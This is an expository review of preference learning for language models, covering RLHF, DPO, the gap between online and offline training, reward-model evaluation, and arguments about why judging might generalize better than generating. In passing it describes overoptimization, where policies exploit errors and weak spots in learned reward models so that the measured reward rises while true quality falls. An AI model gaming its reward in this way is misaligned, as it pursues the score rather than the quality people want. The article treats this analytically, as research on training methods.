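# Do reward models generalize better than policies, and does that explain the gains from preference learning?

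## What is the claim, and which gains is it meant to explain?

Developers can use people's choices between pairs of answers to train a language model in two ways. They can train the policy, which is the language model that generates the answers, directly on those choices. Or they can first train a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score for the answer's quality, and then use its scores to train the policy. The second method often works better. One explanation is that a reward model generalizes to new prompts more reliably than a policy trained on the same data. Papers in the field present this sometimes as a finding and sometimes as a guess.

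### Learning from examples and learning from comparisons

A language model is first pre-trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over a very large body of text. It learns a lot about language and facts this way, but it does not learn to answer questions consistently. The usual next step is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts with example answers, called demonstrations, and adjust the model, or policy, to make those answers more probable. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, call this the behaviourist approach because the model copies what people evidently like without any explicit account of why they like it.

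Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, point out that good demonstrations are expensive to write and that qualities such as politeness or harmlessness rarely reduce to one correct response. People usually find it much easier to say which of two answers is better, so researchers collect preference data, which consists of prompts with two answers each and a label for the better one. In an example the survey takes from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models, the prompt asks who the South African president is. One model replied "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that its information might be out of date. The label marks GPT-4's answer as preferred but doesn't show why or by how much.

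Turning such choices into a score takes a theory of how people choose. The standard one comes from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

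The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a reward higher by 1 gives about 0.73, and a reward higher by 3 gives about 0.95. Because only differences count, adding the same constant to every answer's reward doesn't change the probabilities, and a score of 7 on one prompt need not mean the same as a score of 7 on another.

To build an explicit reward model, developers usually take a copy of the fine-tuned language model, remove the layer that predicts the next token and put in its place a layer that outputs one number. They then adjust the network so that the winning answer $y_w$ in each pair outscores the losing answer $y_l$, by minimising the average over the preference data of

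$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

This is ordinary classification: given two answers, predict which one the person picked.

### With and without a separate reward model

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n. The developer samples n answers from the policy, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. The policy does not change, and every query requires generating n answers instead of one.

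Training goes further. The developer samples answers, scores them with the reward model and adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely, subject to a penalty for drifting from a reference model, normally the fine-tuned model at which training began:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The full sequence, from comparisons to reward model to policy, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The classic algorithm for training the policy is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits the size of each update. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization*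 that the penalty keeps the policy close to the answers on which the reward model is accurate, which implies that the reward model's accuracy is limited.

Their paper is better known for showing that developers can do without the separate reward model. The penalised objective has an exact solution, in which the best policy reweights the reference model's probabilities by the reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

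Here $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

and since $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, it cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. What remains is a reward that anyone can read off a policy by checking how much more likely the policy makes an answer than the reference model does. This is the implicit reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts it into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the policy on the preference data with the same classification loss:

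$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 1, and a policy makes answer A four times as likely as the reference model does and answer B half as likely. The implicit reward gap is then $\log 8$, which corresponds to a predicted 8-in-9 chance that people prefer A. If the label favours B, the loss on that pair is large, and the update strongly raises B's implicit reward relative to A's.

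DPO in this form is offline preference training because it uses only the labelled pairs. Online preference training samples new answers from the policy and scores them with a reward model. PPO works online, and DPO can too if a reward model picks the winner and the loser from freshly sampled answers.

### Two gains in dispute

The claim about reward models serves as an explanation for two different results.

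The older result is that models trained on preferences beat models fine-tuned on demonstrations. Rafailov and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts with GPT-J, a model of 6 billion parameters, and used GPT-4 as the judge. The PPO policy's summaries beat human-written ones 57% of the time, and the DPO policy's did so 61% of the time. Fine-tuning the starting model further on only the preferred summaries did not significantly improve it. This last baseline is useful because it draws on the same preference data. Without it, any advantage of preference training over demonstrations could come from a bigger or better dataset.

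DPO uses no separate reward model, so its gain over supervised fine-tuning cannot come from an explicit reward model generalizing to new prompts. The gain may come only from using the losing answers, which fine-tuning discards. The broader belief that reinforcement learning generalizes better than supervised fine-tuning is also disputed. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that plain supervised fine-tuning generalizes as well or better when the training data are appropriate.

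More surprisingly, online preference training beats offline training on the same labels. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on four public preference datasets: summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and votes from a public chat arena. Both methods used the same loss function. The offline method trained on answers from the fixed dataset, while the online method trained on the policy's own current answers, labelled by a preference model trained on that same dataset. Among policies that had drifted equally far from the starting model, those trained online generally did better. The best online result was also higher on all four datasets, even though the team pooled results from a sweep of settings for the offline method and hardly tuned the online one. However, the policies were judged by a second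 preference model, which the team treated as the truth.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, removed another possible confound by using DPO for both offline and online training. They trained the reward model from the same checkpoint and on the same comparisons as the offline policy. For each prompt they drew 25 answers, ranked them with the reward model and trained on the top and bottom of the list. Online training did better again, and it improved even a policy that offline DPO had already trained on those comparisons. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) reports that a version of DPO that resamples and relabels in rounds also does better than offline DPO.

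In ordinary reinforcement learning this would not be surprising, because a learner that tries new actions receives true rewards for them. But Tang and colleagues stress that in preference training, the rewards for new answers come from a model trained on the old comparisons. Swamy and colleagues explain the difficulty with the data processing inequality, the information-theory theorem that processing a dataset cannot add information to it. A reward model can lose information from the comparisons but cannot add any, and sampling from the policy creates no new human judgements. Swamy and colleagues also prove that training through a reward model and training the policy directly on the comparisons lead to the same policy under idealised conditions, where optimisation is exact and the reward models can express exactly the same reward functions as the policies.

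The online gain must therefore come from the ways practice departs from those conditions, in how a finite network learns from finite data and generalizes to new cases. A difference in generalization between reward models and policies would be one such cause. Swamy and colleagues list it as one of six hypotheses, alongside, for example, better control of drift from the reference model and an easier optimization problem. They say earlier explanations of the gain had implicitly assumed it.

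### The claim in three links

Take preference data on one collection of prompts, and train both a reward model and a policy on it. Then test on prompts from a different distribution, a change that goes by the name of prompt shift. The claim that reward models generalize better, and that this explains the gains, needs all of the following:

- (a) Transfer: the reward model still ranks answers well on the new prompts.
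- (b) Advantage: the reward model loses less quality there than the policy trained on the same data.
- (c) Inheritance: a policy trained against the reward model ends up better on the new prompts because of that advantage.

A reward model can transfer to new prompts without having any advantage over the policy, if the policy transfers just as well. If both do badly on new prompts and the reward model does slightly less badly, it has generalized better than the policy but is still useless as a guide. A reward model may also rank responses better than the policy by the same margin on familiar and unfamiliar prompts. That would be a reason to train against it, but one unrelated to generalization to new prompts.

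Inheritance is the most vulnerable of the three, because training against a reward model changes the answers the model has to score. The policy drifts toward answers unlike any in the preference data (response shift). As Liu and colleagues explain, optimization steers it toward answers that score well whether or not they are good, so a reward model that is accurate on average over the original comparisons can still be wrong about the answers the policy ends up producing. Overoptimization occurs when training pushes a policy so far toward a high learned reward that true quality falls. Best-of-n carries a milder form of this risk, since a larger n makes it easier to find an answer that scores well only because of an error in the reward model.

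An online gain does not by itself support any of the links, since other causes could produce it. Each link needs its own test, and testing whether the reward model generalizes better than the policy requires a measure that applies to both.

Chaudhari and colleagues come close to claiming that reward models generalize better than policies. They write that the premise of learning a reward model is that its generalization error should fall faster than the policy's as the number of labels grows, because supervised learning is often considered simpler than generative modelling. This premise concerns the amount of data rather than a change of prompts, and they offer it as an expectation, without an experiment to support it. They are pessimistic about transfer. Human feedback covers a tiny fraction of possible prompts, and a tiny fraction of possible answers to each, so they expect reward models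 often to assign wrong scores outside that coverage. They add that the benefit of reinforcement learning over other methods depends on accurate scores there. The two views are compatible, since a reward model may generalize badly and a policy worse.

### What two papers from 2023 made of it

*SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) presents the claim both as a hypothesis to test and as an established result. In the abstract and introduction, the hypothesis is that the reward model is the crucial component of RLHF because it generalizes the human signal across a wider distribution of data. According to the background section, "it has been shown" that a reward model uses comparisons more efficiently for this reason, with a citation to earlier work on summarisation by Nisan Stiennon and colleagues.

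The SuperHF experiments bear on the claim only indirectly. SuperHF keeps the reward model but replaces PPO with a simpler loop that samples a batch of answers, fine-tunes on the best-scoring one with a drift penalty, and repeats. On models of about 7 billion parameters, this raised reward scores at least as much as PPO did. The result is good evidence that PPO is not essential, but it doesn't show whether the reward model generalizes better than a policy, because both methods use a reward model.

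The comparison closest to the claim had mixed results. Mukobi and colleagues also fine-tuned a policy on the winning answers from 49,516 of the comparisons used to train the reward model. With GPT-4 as judge, the best SuperHF model had the highest overall rating of eight models but lost head-to-head to this fine-tuned policy, and both PPO-trained models rated poorly. The paper contains some evidence of transfer, since two reward models trained on separate halves of the prompts scored the same answers similarly. But the halves came from one collection, so the shift was small, and two similarly trained models can agree and both be wrong.

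Rafailov and colleagues were more guarded. They had their policies trained on Reddit posts summarise news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. At the better of two sampling settings, GPT-4 preferred the DPO summaries to the reference summaries 36% of the time and the PPO summaries 26% of the time. DPO's lead was therefore ten points, compared with four on Reddit posts with both methods at their best. If explicit reward models gave policies an advantage on unfamiliar input, PPO should have narrowed or reversed that lead, especially since it had also trained on extra unlabelled Reddit prompts.

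The result is weak evidence against the claim. It rests on one PPO run and one DPO run with a small model, PPO is hard to tune, and poor optimisation can produce a bad policy even from a good reward model. The authors called it initial evidence that DPO policies generalize about as well as PPO policies. In their closing discussion, they left for future work the question of how DPO compares with using an explicit reward function outside the training distribution.

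### Learned judges and programmed checkers

All of this concerns learned reward models. Much recent training instead gets its reward from a program that checks answers by rule, either comparing the final number with an answer key or running the submitted code against tests. The program isn't fitted to training data, so it stays accurate when the distribution of prompts changes, provided that each new prompt comes with its own key or tests. Liu and colleagues note that the difficulty with such a checker is finding rare correct answers in an enormous space, rather than estimating a hidden reward from noisy choices.

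Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which are trained against a checker, do well on unfamiliar mathematics. That may be evidence about reinforcement learning, but it isn't evidence about whether learned reward models generalize, because the checker is a rule. The same caution applies to the dispute over whether reinforcement learning generalizes better than fine-tuning, since some of the experiments on both sides also use rule-based rewards. A verifier is a reward model trained on right/wrong labels, so the claim does cover it. Like any other learned reward model, it can make mistakes on unfamiliar kinds of problems, such as accepting a wrong solution as right.

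*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes training reasoning models in successive stages, one using a learned reward model and others using rule-based or execution-based checks. In the reward-model stage, prompts from outside the reward model's own preference data often led to instability or collapse, so the developers used only prompts from that dataset. They found that a larger reward model, with 72 billion parameters, was more resilient to unfamiliar answers from the policy. They also moved mathematics and competitive programming to the stages with checks. In an early run that kept the mathematics prompts in the reward-model stage, performance on AIME25, a test built from a 2025 mathematics competition, dropped by 2%.

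## How can a judge be compared with a generator?

A reward model judges answers and a policy generates them, so researchers test them differently. They usually measure a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of unseen pairs in which it gives the better answer the higher score, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 50%. They usually measure a policy by the quality of its own answers, such as the share of mathematics problems it solves, where guessing scores close to zero.

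A five-point drop on new prompts is therefore worse for a reward model than for a policy. A reward model whose accuracy falls from 55% to 50% can no longer tell good answers from bad ones, while a policy with the same drop still solves ten problems for every eleven it solved before.

Ranking accuracy also depends on the test's design. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reward models can pick the one right answer among four, so guessing earns 25%. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the older *RewardBench* (2024), a drop that reflects both harder material and a lower score for guessing. The source of the answers matters too. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a public preference dataset. On the same prompts, it ranked 76% of pairs correctly when the answers came from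 that dataset, but only 59% when they came from the policy it was meant to train.

There are four ways to put a reward model and a policy on a common scale, and each has a flaw.

### Turn the policy into a judge

Every policy has an implicit reward model, so a tester can compare it with an explicit reward model by having both rank the same pairs of responses. *RewardBench* lists both kinds on one leaderboard. Explicit reward models usually rank pairs more accurately on familiar kinds of prompts, but not under every kind of distribution shift.

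A policy's accuracy at ranking responses doesn't measure how well it generates them. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The researchers trained a policy of about 1 billion parameters on pairs of one valid and one invalid route. Used as an implicit reward model, it ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, slightly more than the explicit reward model's 98.0%. But when asked to generate routes, it did not produce a single valid one.

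An implicit reward model can rank answers correctly even when its policy rarely produces a correct one, because the implicit reward depends on the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. Suppose the reference model produces the correct answer once in a billion attempts, and training raises that to ten in a billion without making any wrong answer likelier. With $\beta$ at 1, the correct answer now outscores every wrong one by at least $\log 10$, so the model ranks every pair correctly, though the policy still almost never gives the correct answer. More generally, Razin, Lin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can score every right answer at least $\delta$ above every wrong one even if training has multiplied the policy's chance of a right answer by no more than $e^{\delta/\beta}$.

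A policy can also generate good answers but rank answers at chance. This happens when it is identical to an excellent reference model, because its implicit reward is then zero for every answer.

Swamy and colleagues point out that comparing DPO's implicit reward model with an explicit one changes two things at once, because DPO builds its score token by token and measures it against a reference model. To separate the two, they trained a third kind of reward model that scores token by token without a reference.

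### Turn the judge into a generator

Best-of-n makes the opposite conversion. The reward model picks one of the policy's n answers, and the tester grades it like any other answer. The reward model and the policy can then both be scored on answer quality, and the picked answers are often better than the policy's unfiltered ones. But the score for the picked answers depends on both models, so it can be hard to tell which of them caused a change.

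Take a generator that is right on 20% of prompts and a verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Of 1,000 answers, 200 are right and 800 are wrong. The verifier accepts 180 of the right ones and 240 of the wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right 43% of the time. On new prompts the verifier gets worse, accepting 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. What happens next depends on the generator:

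| | Familiar prompts | New prompts, generator holds up | New prompts, generator gets worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator's answers that are right | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Right answers accepted, per 1,000 | 180 | 160 | 40 |
| Wrong answers accepted, per 1,000 | 240 | 400 | 475 |
| Accepted answers that are right | 43% | 29% | 8% |

In the middle column, only the verifier has degraded, and considerably, yet filtering still raises the success rate from 20% to 29%. A gain from filtering therefore does not show that the judge generalized better than the generator.

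The gain in points is also a poor measure of the judge. The verifier is equally good in the last two columns, but it adds nine points in one and three in the other. Odds separate the two contributions:

$$\text{odds that an accepted answer is right} = \text{odds that the generator is right} \times \frac{\text{share of right answers accepted}}{\text{share of wrong answers accepted}}$$

The last factor belongs to the verifier alone. It is 3 on familiar prompts and 1.6 on new ones, whatever the generator does.

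The generator also limits best-of-n, since a judge can't pick a right answer that was never sampled. With four independent samples, a generator that succeeds 20% of the time produces at least one right answer on 59% of prompts, and a generator that succeeds 5% of the time does so on 19%. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) accounts for this by comparing the reward model's choice with the best answer available, for every sample size up to 32. On a set of programming problems, many reward models showed overoptimization, beginning to pick worse answers as the number of samples grew.

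The simplest remedy is to hold the generator fixed and change only the judge. Swamy and colleagues did this by giving samples from the same policy to several kinds of reward model. Their test measures response shift, although they call it a test outside the training distribution. Only the answers had changed from training, not the prompts.

### Compare each with a version trained on the new prompts

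Another approach measures how much each model loses by not having trained on the new kind of prompt. The tester trains a second reward model and a second policy on such prompts, then compares each original model with its counterpart.

Suppose the yardsticks do as well on the new prompts as the original pair did on familiar ones. The yardstick verifier then accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, so its ranking accuracy is 80%, counting a pair as half correct when it accepts or rejects both answers. The original verifier accepts 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, so its ranking accuracy is 65%. The yardstick generator is right 20% of the time and the original generator 5%.

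The verifier generalized better when measured against chance. It kept half of its advantage, which fell from 30 points to 15, while the generator kept a quarter of its successes, which fell from 20% to 5%. But the generator generalized better when measured by the relative increase in errors. Its error rate rose by about a fifth, from 80% to 95%, while the verifier's rose by three quarters, from 20% to 35%. We can't tell from these numbers which scale is right, so a result that holds on only one of them is weak evidence.

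This method also needs labels for the new prompts, which developers usually lack when transfer matters most. Razin, Lin and colleagues come close to applying it to judges. Their explicit reward models ranked 75% of pairs correctly on the kind of chat data they had trained on and 62% on mathematics and code, a fall of 13 points. But explicit reward models trained on mathematics ranked 97% of unseen mathematics pairs correctly. Compared with those models, the chat-trained ones fall about 35 points short, although the test sets overlap only in part. Both experiments tested only ranking, so there is no matching figure for a generator.

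### Compare the finished policies

The last method skips the conversion and grades two policies on new prompts, one trained offline and the other online. Developers care most about this comparison, but it is the least useful for explaining any difference between the policies.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists choices that can affect the outcome, including the reinforcement learning algorithm, the policy's architecture, the amount of computation and the training settings. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) likewise notes that a bad final policy doesn't show whether the reward model or the optimization was at fault. *Open Problems* adds that human approval is usually both the training signal and the test. If people tend to approve of confident wrong answers, the reward model will learn to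 approve of them too, and the evaluation will miss the error.

Grading only on new prompts is not enough either, because the lead may be at least as large on familiar ones. The tester needs to grade both policies on both kinds of prompt. If the claim is right, the lead should be larger on the new prompts.

### What "the same data" has to mean

Any of these comparisons can mislead if one model starts with an advantage. A fair test needs the same labels, starting checkpoint, model size and tuning effort for the judge and the generator.

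Leading reward models often break the first condition because, as Swamy and colleagues note, developers tend to train them on a wider range of data than offline policies get. A better score may therefore reflect the data. The checkpoint matters because a model keeps abilities from earlier training. Malik and colleagues found that reward models built on different fine-tuned versions of one model family had different abilities. They also found that training can go much worse if the reward model and the policy come from different lineages. A larger network may rank better only because it has more capacity, which would not be evidence about judging itself.

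Tuning effort is the easiest condition to neglect. Swamy and colleagues gave offline and online training the same optimizer, settings and number of updates. They also spent a long time tuning offline DPO, and its scores ended up well above those in earlier papers. A carelessly tuned offline policy would have made the gain from online training look larger than it was.

Unlabelled prompts are a harder case. A reward model can score answers to prompts that no person has labelled, so online training can use those prompts and offline training can't. On summarisation, Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the training data by adding such prompts, but the policy barely improved. The extra prompts could matter much more under prompt shift, because a developer could train the policy on the new kind of prompt using the reward model's scores. That would be a legitimate benefit of a reward model that transfers,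 but a tester should report it separately from the effect of the labels.

### Does a more accurate reward model produce a better policy?

Much of the evidence about reward models consists of ranking accuracy, because it is easy to measure. But ranking accuracy only loosely predicts the quality of a policy trained with the reward model.

Wen and colleagues built ten reward models from the same language model and the same comparisons, flipping a different share of the labels for each. They used each in turn as the true human preferences and treated the other nine as imperfect copies. For each copy, they measured ranking accuracy and how much of the possible improvement a policy achieved when optimized against it. The rank correlation between the two was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. A correlation of 1 would mean that accuracy put the policies in exactly the right order. Reward models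 with similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies.

The correlation between reward model accuracy and policy quality weakened further when the test prompts differed from the prompts used to grade the policy. As Wen and colleagues paraphrased a larger share of the test prompts, the correlation kept falling for PPO but was less affected for best-of-n. On mathematics, it was 0.61 for best-of-n and 0.15 for PPO. The setting is artificial, since the reward models differed only in label noise, and the PPO runs had no penalty for drifting from the initial policy, which makes overoptimization more likely.

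Frick and colleagues had nine public reward models each pick preferred and rejected answers from 16 samples per prompt, across 8,000 prompts. They used each model's choices to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO, then put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous models. After 12,190 votes, five of the nine policies scored above the original model and four scored slightly below it. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-scoring policy.

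A reward model's accuracy on human votes predicted these scores best, and the evaluations as a whole reached a correlation of 0.77 with them. Scores on *RewardBench* correlated negatively with them. Accuracy in a reward model's weaker categories was a better predictor than its average accuracy, which Frick and colleagues attribute to policies exploiting any weak spot during training. These numbers come from nine reward models, one starting model and one training method. With nine points, a measured correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.95. The team also compared many candidate measures, which tends to inflate the best result.

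Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, report that moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than the most accurate ones. They trained small T5 language models with PPO to answer factual questions and graded the answers for relevance, factuality and completeness. They attribute the result to overfitting when a policy is trained against a very accurate reward model. The evidence for a general paradox is thin, because the graders were also reward models, with accuracies of 70% to 78%, only about one percentage point more accurate than the best reward models under test. Graders that err this often may not reliably identify the better policy.

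Razin, Wang and colleagues offer a better-supported reason for the loose link. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also uses the gaps between them. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to every answer the policy is likely to produce, training barely changes the policy, even if the order is perfect. They prove that the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount grows at least in proportion to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average variance of these scores (the reward variance) at the start of training. Cutting the variance a thousandfold therefore raises this minimum time tenfold.

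One test of the idea used a reward function that was defined as the truth, with its scores squeezed together but kept in the same order. In training a model of 2.8 billion parameters, this perfectly accurate reward model did worse than reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own answers correctly. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The negative correlation is partly due to including the squeezed model, so it does not show that accuracy is harmful in general. In longer runs, the less accurate reward models stopped helping sooner, and true reward sometimes fell. The best reward model also depended on the starting policy, so no single ranking of reward models can hold for every policy.

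None of this applies to best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n. In Swamy and colleagues' summarisation tests, the kinds of reward model that did better on unseen comparisons also picked better answers when n was large. Higher ranking accuracy is therefore fairly good evidence that a reward model will help choose among answers, but much weaker evidence that a policy trained against it will be better.

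## Why might judging carry over to new prompts better than generating?

Ranking tests can show that a reward model has an advantage on new prompts, but not why. Researchers have offered several reasons, most of which concern how much data a judge needs compared with a generator. Applying these reasons to unfamiliar prompts takes an extra step in the argument, which the papers often leave implicit.

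### A short rule and a long list of moves

In reinforcement learning, a designer usually writes down a reward, and an algorithm finds behaviour that earns a lot of it. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner observes an expert, infers a reward that would explain the expert's choices, and then finds its own policy for that reward. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell made the classic case for inferring the reward first. As Swamy and colleagues recount it, a reward is often simpler than the behaviour that earns it, so learning the reward should take fewer examples.

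In a maze, for example, a reward model judging a path only needs to check that it reaches the goal without passing through a wall. It can learn this from some successful paths, each preferred to anything else. To walk the maze, a policy needs to know the best direction at every cell.

A 20 by 20 maze gives a rough sense of how large the difference can be. Suppose the learner knows the walls but not the goal. A judge has 400 candidate rules, one for each possible goal, while a policy that stores a direction for every cell has $4^{400}$ candidates. A candidate that is wrong on more than 5% of cases agrees with $n$ random training examples with probability below $0.95^n$. To be 95% sure of eliminating every such candidate, the judge needs about 175 examples and the policy about 10,900. Fewer examples might be enough, and the real ratio would be smaller because one path passes through many cells.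 The judge still needs less data because the amount required grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, and its simple rule leaves few candidates.

If P is not equal to NP, as most computer scientists believe, then for many problems, a program can check a solution quickly but no program can find one quickly. The Hamiltonian cycles in the previous section are an example. For other tasks, judging is no easier than generating. If the reward for a summary is its word overlap with one particular human-written summary, a judge has to know that text, and anyone who knows it can write it out. It's unclear where people's preferences about ordinary answers fall between these extremes.

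Suppose the learner now moves to a maze it has never seen. The rule "reach the marked exit without crossing a wall" still applies, while a table of directions for the old maze is useless. This is why judging might seem to transfer better, but the example compares a general rule with a memorised table, and a policy that had learned to search for routes would handle the new maze too. A judge can also learn the wrong simple rule. If most successful paths in the training mazes happened to be short, "shorter is better" may fit the labels almost as well as the intended rule, then fail in a maze whose only route is long. A judge needs few examples to learn a simple rule, but those examples may not determine which simple rule is right on new prompts.

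### How quickly the error shrinks

*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman et al., 2025) derives rates for a related comparison. Its imitation learner trains a policy to reproduce $n$ expert solutions. Its verifier-based learner collects right/wrong labels on solutions that the starting model wrote, and uses them to improve the policy. *Learn from What We HAVE* (Li, Mao et al., 2025), a paper on robots, summarises the result. The imitation learner's reward falls short by at least the order of $\sigma_e/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma_e$ measures how much the expert solutions vary. The verifier-based learner's shortfall is at most of order $H/n$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $H$ is the length of a solution.

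The imitation learner therefore needs 100 times as many examples to cut its error tenfold, while the verifier-based learner needs 10 times as many. When expert solutions vary as much as possible, the imitation error is of order $H/\sqrt{n}$. If the number of examples grows in proportion to solution length, the imitation error grows like $\sqrt{H}$ while the verifier-based error stays about the same.

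Imitation is harder when experts vary in their approach, because the copy has to match how often they choose each one. Suppose experts solve half of their problems by algebra and half by trial and error, and algebra works more often. In a sample of 100 solutions, the number using algebra will typically differ from 50 by about five. If the sample contains too little algebra, the copy uses it too rarely and does worse than the experts. Such errors shrink like $1/\sqrt{n}$. A reward model fitted to exact right/wrong labels, like the maze judge, can rule out wrong candidates with each example, so its error falls like $1/n$.

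Li and colleagues consider doors that look identical, although some open by pushing and some by pulling. Demonstrations can therefore pair the same image with different actions. In simulated tests on opening objects such as cabinets, a generator that received the history of earlier attempts had a failure rate of 20%. The rate was 2% when a generator without that history proposed several actions and a learned verifier with the history chose among them. Some of that gain may come from the verifier's training data, which included labelled failures.

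The theorem requires the expert solutions to vary, and imitation can do better when they vary little. The starting model must also produce answers clearly better than its average reasonably often, a condition called anti-concentration, and the true reward must belong to a finite set of candidates. Setlur and colleagues don't assume that verifying is easier to learn than generating, so their argument doesn't depend on the one about simplicity.

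The theorem doesn't cover prompt shift, because its test problems come from the same distribution as its training problems. The two learners also receive different data, expert solutions for one and labelled attempts for the other. The result therefore helps explain why training with rewards can beat fine-tuning on demonstrations, but not why online preference training beats offline DPO, since both learn from the same comparisons.

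A judge can also be useful without being very accurate. Li and colleagues prove that best-of-n beats taking a single sample as long as the verifier is right more than half the time. If the generator and the verifier are each right 90% of the time, choosing between two samples raises the success rate from 90% to 97%. Best-of-n would still help on new prompts if the verifier's accuracy there stayed above 50%. However, Li and colleagues assume that the verifier is equally accurate on every answer. A verifier that is right 70% of the time overall but usually accepts the particular mistakes the generator makes could still lower the success rate.

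### What pretraining already supplies

Reward models may also generalize well because they build on what a language model learned in pretraining. Pretraining text contains reviews, complaints, corrections and moral arguments, so the language model has probably learned to represent qualities such as accuracy and rudeness. A reward model may then need to learn little more than how to turn those representations into a score. This fits the way developers build reward models, by replacing only the last layer of a language model. Since pretraining covers a far wider range of prompts than any preference dataset, a reward model that relies on it might handle prompts that the dataset lacks.

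Judging also allows more caution than generating, because a developer can treat an uncertain score as low and pick a different answer, whereas a policy has to produce something. But this requires a reliable measure of the judge's uncertainty. The standard training objective uses each score without adjusting for uncertainty.

The main weakness of the pretraining argument is that the policy starts from the same pretrained network, with the same knowledge. The argument works only if this knowledge is easier to use for judging than for generating. That is plausible, because a reward model has to combine its knowledge into one number at the end of an answer, while a policy has to use it to set the probability of every token. Until someone shows that this difference matters on unfamiliar prompts, pretraining is a reason to expect both models to transfer.

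### The detour adds no information

All of these arguments face the objection that Swamy and colleagues draw from the data processing inequality. Write $D$ for the preference data, $\hat r$ for a reward model trained on it and $\hat\pi$ for a policy trained against that reward model. If the models start with the same knowledge, whatever $\hat\pi$ learns about people's preferences has to pass through $\hat r$, and whatever $\hat r$ learns has to come from $D$. For any such chain,

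$$I(\text{preferences};\hat\pi) \;\le\; I(\text{preferences};\hat r) \;\le\; I(\text{preferences}; D)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In principle, training against a reward model doesn't need new samples from the policy, because a powerful enough computer could calculate the best policy directly from the reward model.

But the inequality doesn't show that training a reward model first is worse, because a DPO policy also learns from $D$ and faces the same limit. Training in two steps can still extract more of the usable information than training the policy directly. The objection also weakens if the reward model is built on a larger or better pretrained network, which may bring knowledge about quality that neither the comparisons nor the policy contains.

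### Why both methods can reach the same policy

Swamy and colleagues' equivalence theorems make the objection more precise. The simpler theorem leaves out the reference model and replaces the drift penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its answers varied. Any policy can score a whole answer by its log-probability, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The theorem assumes that the reward models can express exactly the scoring functions that policies define in this way.

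Now fit a policy directly to the comparisons, using its log-probabilities as scores in the Bradley–Terry formula, and fit a reward model to the same comparisons. Both fits minimise the same loss over the same set of functions. If the minimum is unique, they find the same function:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \log \pi_{\text{direct}}(y \mid x)$$

Next, we train a policy against this reward model. With the entropy bonus, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{\hat r(x,y)}$. Since $\hat r = \log \pi_{\text{direct}}$, this exponential equals $\pi_{\text{direct}}$, whose probabilities already sum to one. The best policy is therefore the same one that direct training found.

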